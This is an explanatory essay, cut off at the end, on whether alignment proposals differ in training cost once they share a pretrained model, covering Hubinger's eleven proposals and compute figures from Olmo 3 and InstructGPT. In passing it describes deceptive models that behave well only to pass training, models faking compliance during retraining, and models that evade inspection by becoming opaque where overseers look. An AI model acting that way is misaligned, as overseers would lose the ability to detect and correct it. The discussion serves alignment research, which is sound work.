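# Do training costs still separate AI alignment proposals once they share a pretrained model?

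## What is training competitiveness, and what does training a model cost?

Training competitiveness is one of the standards by which AI safety researchers judge a plan for building safe advanced AI. A plan meets it if a team that is ahead of its rivals could train its system in the way the plan requires and still be ahead when it finished. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which compares plans for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them.

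Whether a plan is training-competitive depends on how much training costs and how much of that cost a team would pay under any plan. Both depend on how developers now build models.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with pretraining, in which a program runs the model on a very large body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and many facts, but it only continues text, and it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

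Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually start by fine-tuning on examples. They collect good answers to sample requests and train the model to predict those answers, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without being shown an answer. A grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

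The grader can be a person, a model or a few lines of code, and the choice affects the cost a lot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and the reward model then grades the rollouts. Jan Leike, who worked on this at OpenAI, lists seven steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, fine-tuning on them, collecting comparisons, training reward models, the RL itself, and human evaluation. They run one after another, and each typically needs some debugging. Tasks with checkable answers are simpler, because a short program can check a maths answer against a known solution or run a set of tests on a piece of code. Developers rely on such tasks for capability RL, which is RL done to make a model better at things like mathematics,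 coding or computer use.

Few companies publish the resources each stage of training uses. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete account of how they trained a model with 32 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained it in two shorter stages on selected text, one rich in mathematics and code and the other mostly long documents. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and RL, much of it on checkable tasks. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training.

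Those nine days overstate post-training's share of the computing, since some of its jobs ran on only 64 chips. They also include trial and error. The team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for the fine-tuning stage alone, and lost at least a day of RL to instability.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

The usual unit for amounts of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains.

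The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies under that law give two ways to calculate the number. The first is to estimate that training a large model of the standard design takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. (Roughly two of the six are used to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.) The second is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reached, known as utilisation.

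Both methods can be applied to Olmo 3's main pretraining run. The first gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second starts from the roughly 977,000 GPU-hours the run took (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 41% utilisation, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Part of the gap is time lost to crashes, which the reported durations include. A gap this size is typical of such estimates. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. These estimates are too imprecise to support a claim that one training method uses 10% more compute than another, unless the same people measured both in the same way.

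The dollar cost of training is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price. At $2 an hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the 56 days at $2.75 million. Converting FLOP to dollars also requires the utilisation, which is the share of peak performance that the chips reach. Halving it doubles the cost of the same number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, and the appendix to their analysis uses a lower range still.

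Most of the time in an RL run goes to generating text. In the training of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a pair of Cantonese reasoning models, a typical step of the main RL stage took 889 seconds for the larger model, including 770 seconds to generate rollouts. The average rollout was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and these took up most of the wall-clock time.

RL also multiplies the computation done per problem. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models each prompt as requiring K rollouts of G tokens, followed by an update on all K × G of them. If generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, eight rollouts of 1,000 tokens for one maths problem use as much compute as pretraining on nearly 11,000 tokens. Checking the answers adds almost nothing, but only because the grader is a trivial program. Many alignment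 proposals call for a grader that is itself a large model, or a person helped by one.

Olmo 3 is a small model. The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, several hundred times as much as Olmo 3's. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch data showing that the most expensive single runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023.

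Even these sums leave out much of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The cost of the final run would therefore understate the cost of a training method that is cheap to run once but hard to get right.

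Official FLOP counts are also incomplete, because the European Commission lets developers leave out the compute they spend on safety evaluations and on training reward models. That is reasonable for deciding which models to regulate, but evaluation and grading are where alignment methods tend to differ.

### Hubinger's test, read closely

Hubinger asks four questions about each proposal. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective, rather than some other goal that happened to earn good scores. Training competitiveness is about the cost of training, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would be good enough at the things people want advanced AI for.

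The last two criteria are there because safety alone isn't enough. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world where it would have been anyway. A proposal has to lower the overall risk, for instance by showing others how to build safe systems or by helping with further alignment research, and it can't do that if nobody can afford to build the system.

A proposal passes the third test if "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" could use it "without completely throwing away that lead". The test therefore assumes that some team is ahead, and the result depends on the size of that team's lead as well as on the method. A training procedure that delays a project by three months is acceptable for a team with a year's lead, but it would wipe out a six-week lead. If leads shrink, a proposal that used to pass can fail even though its training cost hasn't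 changed.

The definition also doesn't say how long a reasonable lead is or how much of it a team may use. The word "completely" suggests a lenient standard, since, read literally, it would pass a team that used up most of its lead and kept a little. Hubinger doesn't specify which resources count, either. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, recorded the same year, he speaks of spending "time and effort and energy and compute and data". His judgements on the eleven proposals are therefore conditional, of the form "this could be expensive if".

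The test also applies to the process of making the system, not the system itself. A model that is prohibitively expensive to train but works extremely well fails this test, though it would still count as performance-competitive.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and several co-authors changed the test to "implementation competitiveness", which no longer refers to a lead. A proposal fails if it is significantly harder to carry out than "competing alternatives", for example because it needs more compute or data. This version is easier to apply, but the result depends on which alternatives are chosen. The co-authors argue that if their approach turns out to need tools for inspecting a model's internals, every other safe approach built on language models will need the same tools, so theirs is no less competitive. That is a fair comparison among safe approaches, but against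 a rival who skips the inspection, all the extra work counts as a disadvantage.

### Two other ways to divide the costs

Two months before Hubinger's paper, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) divided the subject differently. It calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if it can be ready as soon, or nearly as soon. Which of these matters depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI to cross some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage. In that world, a project would lose if its system arrived 100 days late, even if the system were twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead took over the economy gradually, over decades, the price would matter a great deal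 and the 100-day delay would hardly matter.

Leike's classification starts from the alignment tax, a common term for the disadvantages of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The definition on the forum LessWrong includes extra developer time, compute and money, as well as worse performance. The tax can range from zero, which leaves nobody a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to so high that aligning the system makes it useless. Leike separates three taxes. A performance tax is any loss of ability that alignment causes, which he prefers to measure by the extra compute a user needs to make up for it. A development tax covers researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release.

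Leike's definition starts from a model that has already been pretrained, whereas Hubinger's test covers the whole training procedure.

| What a method may cost | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense of building the system | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Delay before it is ready | Training competitiveness | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Expense of running it | Performance competitiveness, by implication | Cost | Performance tax |
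| Weaker results | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |

Suppose a lab leaves training unchanged but has its model answer every question twice and uses a safety check to pick which answer to deliver. The method costs almost nothing to develop and causes no delay, so it easily passes Hubinger's test for training competitiveness and is also date-competitive. But every answer takes twice as much computing. By Leike's measure, that is a performance tax of 100%, and he thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch.

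### The two questions

In 2020 it was unclear whether advanced AI would come from language models, and the eleven proposals started from quite different kinds of training. In 2023, *Conditioning Predictive Models* reported that the vast majority of the compute used to train a large language model went into pretraining. If most proposals can start from the same base model, most of their training cost is the same, and they differ only by a modest amount spent after pretraining.

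More recent training runs complicate this. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best RL run for another 21 days, and the model kept improving. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, RL on checkable tasks took 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training together took 327. So RL can use most of the compute for a team that starts from a free base model, and a safety method that needed more compute per rollout would add to that share. These figures exclude the original pretraining, which someone else had done, so they don't show that RL used more compute than pretraining.

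Does a shared base model erase the cost differences between alignment proposals? And if it does, does large-scale reinforcement learning bring them back?

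## What did the 2020 comparison say about the cost of each proposal?

Hubinger gives each of the eleven proposals a paragraph or two on training competitiveness. The judgements are conditional, and none includes an estimate of compute, money or time. Hubinger says in a footnote that the proposals appear in the order that is easiest to teach, so the first isn't meant to be the best or the least expensive. The proposals are Hubinger's versions of ideas that mostly came from other people, who might have described them differently.

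### The parts the proposals have in common

Nearly every proposal combines a way to train a capable model with a way to check that it is safe, and the same few methods recur across proposals.

The most common is amplification, an idea from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. A person answers a question with help from a model, for example by handing it parts of the question. Developers train the model to match their joint answer, give the person the improved model, and repeat. Hubinger writes M for the model and Amp(M) for the person with the model's help. With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. To limit human labour, the model can stand in for the person on a fixed fraction of the questions, or whenever it is confident.

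The safety checks rely on transparency tools, methods for examining what a model computes internally. They are mainly meant to detect deceptive models, which behave well in training only to get through it. Under intermittent oversight, a person assisted by a model inspects the new model at intervals. Under relaxed adversarial training, the same overseer estimates how likely the new model is to do something catastrophic, and the training program adjusts it to lower that estimate.

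Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Hubinger's paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* on 3 June 2020, in an issue that also covered OpenAI's new language model, GPT-3. He grouped the eleven proposals by how they work. Seven combine a technique for catching bad behaviour with a recursive training method, in which models help people to supervise models. Two use non-recursive training, and the last two, microscope AI and STEM AI, restrict what the system does or what it knows about. Shah read the cost test leniently, as requiring only that a team keep some of its lead, and didn't discuss the verdicts on individual proposals.

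Sorting the proposals by what drives their cost gives different groups.

| Main cost driver | Proposal | How it works | When it could be expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments that are hard to simulate | RL with transparency tools | An agent learns in a world of other agents where honesty, cooperation and accepting correction pay off. People then inspect it. | The environment is very complex or includes the real world |
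| Learning by imitation | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. An assisted person inspects it at intervals. | Imitation teaches too little per example, or the model keeps failing inspection |
| Learning by imitation | Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The model learns by the same imitation, and also trains to pass the inspection. | As above, and the extra oversight is a burden |
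| Human feedback | Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A model learns to give answers that an assisted person approves of. | The model's internals become harder to inspect |
| Human feedback | Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | For one kind of task, a reward model learns from human feedback and an agent trains against it. The agent halts in unfamiliar situations. | Other ways to teach loosely defined tasks work better |
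| Human feedback | Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Reward modelling covers many tasks, with earlier models helping people to give the feedback. | Reward modelling doesn't work well for one general model |
| A human judge | Debate with transparency tools | Two copies of a model argue in front of a person and can inspect each other's internals. | Judges can't supply enough decisions |
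| An added RL objective | Amplification with auxiliary RL | A model imitates an assisted person and also earns reward when its answers help that person do well in an environment. | The environment is costly to run |
| Training two models together | Amplification alongside RL | A question-answering model learns to explain an RL agent while the agent trains. Developers then discard the agent. | The agent is too hard to predict |
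| Extracting knowledge from a predictor | Microscope AI | A model learns to predict data. People study its internals to learn what it found, and make the decisions themselves. | Reading out the knowledge is slow |
| How hard STEM problems are to learn | STEM AI | A model trains only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it has no detailed picture of people. | Such problems are harder to learn than language |

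### Reinforcement learning and the escape clause

Hubinger's plainest warning about cost concerns the first proposal, RL with transparency tools. This proposal would imitate the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative, and Hubinger cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game for simulated agents as an early example of such work. Language models can train on text that already exists, but RL data have to come from the model's own current behaviour, so developers must keep running the environment to get more. The model also learns relatively little from each attempt. Hubinger thinks this could make full-scale RL much less training-competitive than simple language modelling. The gap would widen if the features that make the environment reward honesty and cooperation also make it harder to simulate.

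Hubinger then adds that if RL is needed to do anything powerful and simple language modelling isn't enough, "whether or not language modeling is easier is a moot point". A team doesn't lose its lead by doing extra training that its rivals have to do too. It was an open question in 2020 whether RL was needed, and he saw a possible alternative. Even if advanced AI had to be able to pursue goals through action, a model might learn this by imitating people, who can already do it.

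The clause removes the difference between RL and language modelling, but not what the safety features add to the environment. A rival that also needs RL can run it in a plain environment that rewards only results. A team following the first proposal could therefore lose its lead even if everybody used RL, because it alone would have to simulate a society of agents in which cooperation is rewarded.

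### What imitation has to achieve

For the two versions of imitative amplification, training cost depends first on sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Hubinger expects that imitating human language, with some techniques to improve efficiency, will be competitive for thinking tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Imitative amplification would therefore pass the test if people mainly want advanced AI for thinking tasks.

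In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives more reasons for doubt. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the answer the assisted person gave, which may provide little training signal. Collecting the human answers could be very difficult, and a model that learns only by imitation may not pick up powerful long-term planning. He concludes that "we really don't know", but he is somewhat optimistic because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done so well on a very similar task.

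The paper's discussion of inner alignment adds a further condition. The method is training-competitive only if the model compresses what it imitates, finding a shorter way to the same answer. Suppose the person consults the model five times for each question. If each new model reproduced all five consultations, it would take five times as long to answer as the one before, and after three rounds an answer would take 125 times as long.

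But the compression that makes imitative amplification practical to train also makes the safety check less reliable, which weakens one of the arguments for trusting the method. The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets that the model learned to imitate, but a model that compresses those targets well can become stronger than they are. Nothing then guarantees that the model is weaker than the overseer inspecting it.

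### Paying for checks that a model may fail

Intermittent oversight creates another cost because models may hardly ever pass the check if training doesn't naturally make them transparent enough to inspect. Hubinger borrows a comparison from Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, and says that finding a problem before release gives developers a "mulligan", the golfer's term for a second try at a bad shot. Unlike golfers, developers have to pay for the second try, because they throw the model away and train again.

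Relaxed adversarial training uses more oversight to make failure less likely. The overseer has to supply judgements for use in training, which could take significantly more of the overseer's time, but the model is trained directly to pass the overseer's check. Hubinger says this is the more efficient of the two methods only if it makes the oversight significantly more likely to work.

A model trained with relaxed adversarial training could overfit to its overseer, learning to satisfy it without being safe, for instance by becoming harder to interpret in the places the overseer inspects. The model would then pass the check and training would finish on time, so the method would appear to have a low training cost even though the check hadn't shown that the model was safe. A high pass rate therefore isn't enough to show that relaxed adversarial training costs less. Hubinger asks how hard it is,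 under each method, to find a model that is demonstrably not catastrophic.

Approval-based amplification could make the check harder to pass. Scoring a model on a person's approval gives it an incentive to hide how it gets that approval, and if its internals become hard to understand, the overseer will find it harder to be confident that it is safe.

Hubinger discusses failed checks as a training cost only for the two kinds of imitative amplification and for approval-based amplification, but other proposals depend on checks too. People have to inspect the RL agent before they release it. Developers of microscope AI have to halt training if the predictor starts to pursue its own goals, and developers of STEM AI have to confirm that the model isn't thinking about anything outside its subject. A failed check would be expensive in each of these cases, so Hubinger's omission of that cost doesn't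 make these proposals cheaper.

### Feedback, demonstrations and judges

In three of the proposals, people evaluate what a model does, which is generally easier than doing it themselves. Hubinger suggests that for approval-based amplification, this should give a much richer training signal than an automatic measure of how far the model's answer is from a person's, and so make training more efficient. But he adds that a powerful language model could compute the distance, and its measurements might be fairly rich too. They would also be more convenient mathematically, since the training program could calculate directly how to change the model to reduce the distance.

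A reader of the blog version of the paper objected that a score contains far less information than a complete answer. Hubinger replied that in many cases evaluation teaches more than imitation, giving the example of RL compared with copying recorded behaviour. Both points can be true, because a written demonstration contains more information than a single score, while the score is feedback on what the model itself did, including mistakes that a good demonstration would never contain.

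Narrow reward modelling also needs only feedback, which may be more reliable than demonstrations and easier to get. It can use competing methods too. For example, developers could build a first reward model with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and then improve that model with feedback. Even so, Hubinger was quite uncertain which method would be best for teaching poorly defined tasks.

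Recursive reward modelling has to produce one general model that can handle a collection of such tasks, which is much more demanding. It has a possible advantage over the approval-based method, which scores one step at a time, because it can reward the result of a long series of actions and so teach a model which of its earlier actions mattered. But training on long-run results has a safety drawback, because it makes a model harder to keep "myopic", meaning that it doesn't choose its answers for their later consequences. Hubinger hopes to rule out deception by checking that a model is myopic.

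Debate also relies on people's judgement, and the difficulty is getting enough of it. Debate trains a model by RL against itself, as in the systems that mastered Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Those systems could play as many games as their developers had computing power for because a program decided who had won, but a person has to judge each debate, so there is much less data and the model has to learn much more from each game. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger says getting data is probably the biggest problem for debate.

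Another reader of the blog version extended the worry to every proposal that needs human feedback. A chess program that had to wait for a person's comment on each move could hardly compete with AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. Someone replied that a real but expensive solution would still be a big improvement on having none. That's true for safety, but such a proposal would fail the test of training competitiveness.

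To reduce the human time that debate requires, Hubinger suggests training a model to predict the judge's decisions and training the debaters against those predictions. Reward models already play the equivalent role in reinforcement learning from human feedback. He warns that this approach could create safety and competitiveness problems. For instance, a debater might learn to make arguments that the model wrongly predicts would convince a human judge.

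### Two ways to add reinforcement learning to amplification

Amplification with auxiliary RL trains a single model to imitate the assisted person and also rewards it when its answers help that person succeed in some environment. Hubinger thinks the reward could make training significantly more competitive than imitation alone, although running the environment adds to the cost. Imitation may also help the RL, because rewards can be rare and imitation gives the model something to learn from between them.

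The benefit may not last, however. For safety, Hubinger would generally prefer to reduce the weight of the RL objective until only imitation is left, because the behaviour of a tree of people is easier to understand than behaviour that succeeds in an RL environment. It's unclear whether the model would then keep the abilities it gained from RL. It is most likely to keep them if the tree of people could do the same things, and if success at the RL task is correlated with good imitation.

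Debate is a candidate for such a task, and Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (February 2020) describes how it could be combined with amplification. Two assisted copies of the model argue, and the winner earns a reward. Training also moves the model's answers towards those of the assisted person. The debate ends once the assisted person judges an argument to be a sufficient answer. If the first argument is always enough, the procedure is the same as imitative amplification. Developers would therefore need to run further rounds of argument only on questions where imitation falls short.

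In amplification alongside RL, developers train two separate models: an RL agent, and a question-answerer trained to give a person all the information needed to predict the agent and match its performance. The developers then discard the agent and release only the question-answerer. Hubinger says that this could be significantly more training-competitive than other forms of amplification, because the RL agent can learn with few restrictions, or significantly less, because there are two models to train and the agent may be very hard to predict. He compares the transfer from agent to question-answerer to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and notes that distillation was already fairly practical in 2020. The comparison is less reassuring if the question-answerer must also end up imitating people, since predicting the agent may not help with that.

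### Predictors and scientists

Microscope AI gets perhaps the most favourable verdict, at least for the first step, training a powerful predictor. Hubinger thought this was likely to be competitive, given the success of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The second step is extracting the predictor's knowledge, and he said only that its cost probably depends a lot on how good the transparency tools are. With weak tools, a team could finish training its predictor at the same time as its rivals and then spend years trying to work out what it had learned.

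Hubinger's assessment of STEM AI depends on how hard it will be for machine learning to solve difficult scientific problems compared with problems in language or robotics. It doesn't address the training method. He mentions progress in theorem proving and protein folding but leaves open how far it would go.

### Which proposals come out cheaper?

Eleven proposals make 55 pairs. Hubinger directly compares training costs for about a dozen of those pairs, if a remark about imitative amplification is counted for both versions of it. The table below lists those comparisons and a few that follow from them.

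| Comparison | Which looks easier to train competitively | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RL with transparency tools and plain language modelling | Language modelling, unless RL is necessary | Stated, but language modelling isn't one of the eleven |
| RL with transparency tools and imitative amplification | Imitative amplification, with the same exception | Inferred from the row above |
| RL with transparency tools and the predictor in microscope AI | The predictor, leaving aside the cost of reading it | Inferred in the same way |
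| Approval-based and imitative amplification | Approval-based, unless it makes checks harder to pass | Stated |
| Recursive reward modelling and imitative amplification | Recursive reward modelling, as regards human data | Stated |
| Recursive reward modelling and approval-based amplification | Recursive reward modelling, for long tasks | Stated |
| Narrow and recursive reward modelling | Narrow, because it covers only one kind of task | Inferred |
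| Amplification with auxiliary RL and imitative amplification | Auxiliary RL, if the environment is cheap enough to run | Stated |
| Amplification with auxiliary RL and RL with transparency tools | Auxiliary RL, because imitation fills in for rare rewards | Inferred from a remark about "pure RL" |
| Relaxed adversarial training and intermittent oversight | Either | Stated, and left open |
| Amplification alongside RL and other forms of amplification | Either | Stated, and left open |

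Imitative amplification ranks lower in most of the stated comparisons that favor one proposal over another. Yet in the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger says that imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training is the proposal he works on most and is probably most optimistic about. The features that might make the others cheaper to train, such as approval scores and long-run rewards, also make their safety harder to establish.

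The rows don't form a ranking, because each comparison covers only one part of what training requires. Recursive reward modelling may beat the approval-based method on long tasks, and the approval-based method may beat imitation because its signal is richer. But recursive reward modelling also has to train reward models, and Hubinger never weighs that extra training against the reduction in human demonstrations.

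Most pairs of proposals can't be compared by cost. The paper doesn't rank debate, microscope AI or STEM AI against any other proposal. Debate needs a great many human decisions, while microscope AI needs people who can make sense of a network's internals, and the paper gives no common unit for comparing the two. Hubinger says that recursive reward modelling and amplification with auxiliary RL both help on long tasks, but doesn't say which would cost less.

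One reader of the blog version questioned whether training cost could be separated from performance. If more training always improves a model, the reader argued, then a method that produces weak models just needs more training. Others answered that most methods eventually level off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did, and that developers pay for training once but have weak performance for as long as they use the system. That levelling off is a good reason to keep training cost and performance as separate criteria. The reader's point still matters for the table, because one method can be called cheaper than another only if their models are about equally capable, and Hubinger doesn't specify a level of capability.

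### What the paper assumed about pretraining

Language models appear in several of the verdicts, in different roles. Hubinger treats language modelling as the cheaper alternative to RL, says a language model might measure the distance between answers in imitative amplification, and cites GPT-2 as evidence that microscope AI could have a good predictor. He never supposes that a developer buys one large pretrained model and then chooses which of the eleven proposals to add to it.

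Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) had already described two options for developers who want to use a safety scheme such as debate. They can train a system in the scheme from scratch, but it will probably be much weaker than one trained with the best available data and objectives. Or they can train the strongest system they can and then retrain it for the scheme. This keeps the system competitive, but the starting point may be a capable model with goals of its own, which could learn to fake compliance during retraining.

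Hubinger answered in the comments that amplification and debate rest on a bet that language modelling alone is enough. He argued that language contains enough structure for a model to learn high-level thinking from it, and that developers could do without the things a model can't learn that way, such as fine motor control. If the bet proved correct, the safe method and the strongest method would use much the same kind of training, and choosing the safe method would no longer carry a large penalty. He thought the bet was probably good, but said that people who relied on it should state it more often.

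Christiano doubted that training a model to predict text or copy people would be enough, but he didn't think amplification depended on that, since developers could add whatever other training they needed. But he normally imagined training an agent and a question-answerer together from the start, instead of pretraining a model and fine-tuning it afterwards. Apart from the danger of deception, he expected a question-answerer trained later to be less capable than the agent it was supposed to explain, because it couldn't draw on everything the agent had learned from its main task. It would then be a poor source of rewards or of warnings about catastrophic behaviour.

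Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. Christiano thought it probably would. He hoped that a model that could both play and explain itself would be only slightly larger than one that could only play, and take only slightly longer to train.

In a later post about kinds of competitiveness, Kokotajlo rated amplification as less competitive on cost than on date. Christiano replied in a comment that it was meant to come within about 10% of the cost and performance of the alternatives. The overhead would be small, he explained, if building and running the reward function took little compute compared with training the model. Even a reward function that took a fair amount of compute could be acceptable if developers needed it for only a minority of the model's attempts. He called it a big open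 question whether this was possible, and thought the best version of amplification at the time was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned as models grew.

The 10% is a fraction of the cost of training the whole system. If an agent and a question-answerer learn together from the first step, the safety method is part of the main training run, and there is no finished base model for a team using a different method to start from.

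## How does sharing one pretrained model shrink the differences?

Developers now usually finish a base language model before they decide how to align it. All methods that can start from that base model have the same pretraining cost, so their costs differ only in what developers spend afterwards.

### The formula

Let P be the cost of pretraining and A_i the extra cost of alignment method i. A developer who uses method i pays P + A_i in total, and one who uses method j pays P + A_j. As a fraction of the cheaper total, the gap between them is

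(A_i − A_j) / (P + A_j)

When P is large, this fraction is small even if A_i is many times A_j. Suppose pretraining costs 1,000 units, one method costs 1 and another costs 10. The totals are then 1,001 and 1,010, which differ by less than 1%.

The result holds only if the methods can start from the same pretrained model and their own costs stay small compared with P. Some proposals can't start from a shared model, and costs are less certain to stay small now that developers do much more reinforcement learning. Both conditions held for the first widely used model of this kind.

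### The InstructGPT figures

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI tried two methods that can be compared directly: supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written, and RL from human feedback. These resemble the imitation and reward modelling in the 2020 proposals, without the amplification or transparency tools.

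"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the RL took 60. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The RL used about twelve times as much compute as the fine-tuning. With pretraining included, the totals are 3,700 for RL and 3,644.9 for fine-tuning, a gap of about 1.5%. For the totals to differ by 10%, the RL would have had to use about 75 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

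Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days may have gone to continued pretraining rather than to RL itself. Early RL runs made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text during the RL, with eight pieces of text for each of the 256,000 rollouts. If each piece filled the model's 2,000-token window, that comes to about 4.1 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, processing them would take about 50 petaflop/s-days. That would leave only about 10 for generating, grading and learning from the rollouts.

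The grader also took little compute, because the reward model had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the model it graded. The team considered a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but found it less stable to train, and it would have greatly increased the compute needed for RL. A developer who needs a grader as large as the model it grades can therefore expect a higher A_i than InstructGPT's.

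People preferred the RL model's answers to the fine-tuned model's about 73% of the time, so an extra 1.5% of total compute made the answers clearly better. RL also helped users more than a larger base model would have. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

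But following a customer's instructions is an easy kind of alignment. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) acknowledges that people can check most of the tasks its customers set, and that RL from human feedback probably won't be enough to align much more capable systems. The InstructGPT numbers are good evidence of how a shared base affects a cost comparison, but much weaker evidence about the cost of debate or recursive reward modelling, which are meant for tasks that people can't easily check.

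### Adding people and failed runs

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, repeats the compute figures and points out that they leave out human labour. OpenAI put that labour at about 20,000 hours of human feedback, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. For the training data, about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 requests and ranked answers to about 33,000, comparing four to nine answers each time.

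The figures also cover only the finished models. The team tried five learning rates when fine-tuning the largest model. If each trial was a full run, fine-tuning took about 25 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give the fraction.

Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, makes a rough guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that its total development cost, including staff, software, labelling and compute, was 5–20% of GPT-3's. For compute alone, the share was under 2%.

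With costs of that size, sharing a base shrinks the differences less. If one method costs 5% as much as developing the base and another costs 20%, the totals are 1.05 and 1.20 times the cost of the base, so a fourfold difference between the methods becomes a 14% difference in total cost. Leike's range expresses his uncertainty about a single project, so this isn't an estimate of how far two real methods differ. But it shows that comparing compute alone can make the gap look much smaller than it is.

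Leike adds that most of the development cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. The same work would cost 0.5–2% as much as developing a base model ten times as expensive as GPT-3, and 50–200% as much as developing one a tenth as expensive. By this reasoning, differences between methods should matter least to the developers of the largest models. But Leike also says that an expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, so the percentage probably falls more slowly than that.

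Unlike staff time, compute rises with the number of parameters in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so a larger model doesn't by itself make fine-tuning a smaller share of the compute. The share falls if developers pretrain on more text and keep the fine-tuning data the same.

Leike also considers a very large tax, in a case where AI systems do the research needed to align the next generation of AI. Suppose this research would take compute worth 1% of the cost of developing the new system, and using an aligned model to do it adds a tax of 1,000%. The tax is ten times the original amount, so the research now costs 11% instead of 1%. If the rest of the system costs 100 units, the total rises from 101 to 111, or about 10%.

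The example is about the cost of using AI for research, not the cost of a training method, but the arithmetic is the same, and it shows where the argument stops working. Leike thinks even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable in some cases. But if the work starts at 1% of the system's cost, a hundredfold tax would add as much as the whole system cost. He also warns that the reasoning fails if each generation of AI has a much higher tax than the one before, because the taxes would then compound.

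### Who has made the argument?

Several people have published the first half of this argument. Ouyang and colleagues call the cost of increasing alignment "modest relative to pretraining", and OpenAI repeated the point later that year, hoping to persuade other companies to invest more in alignment. Both compared the cost of one alignment method with the cost of the base model and showed that a company could afford to use the method.

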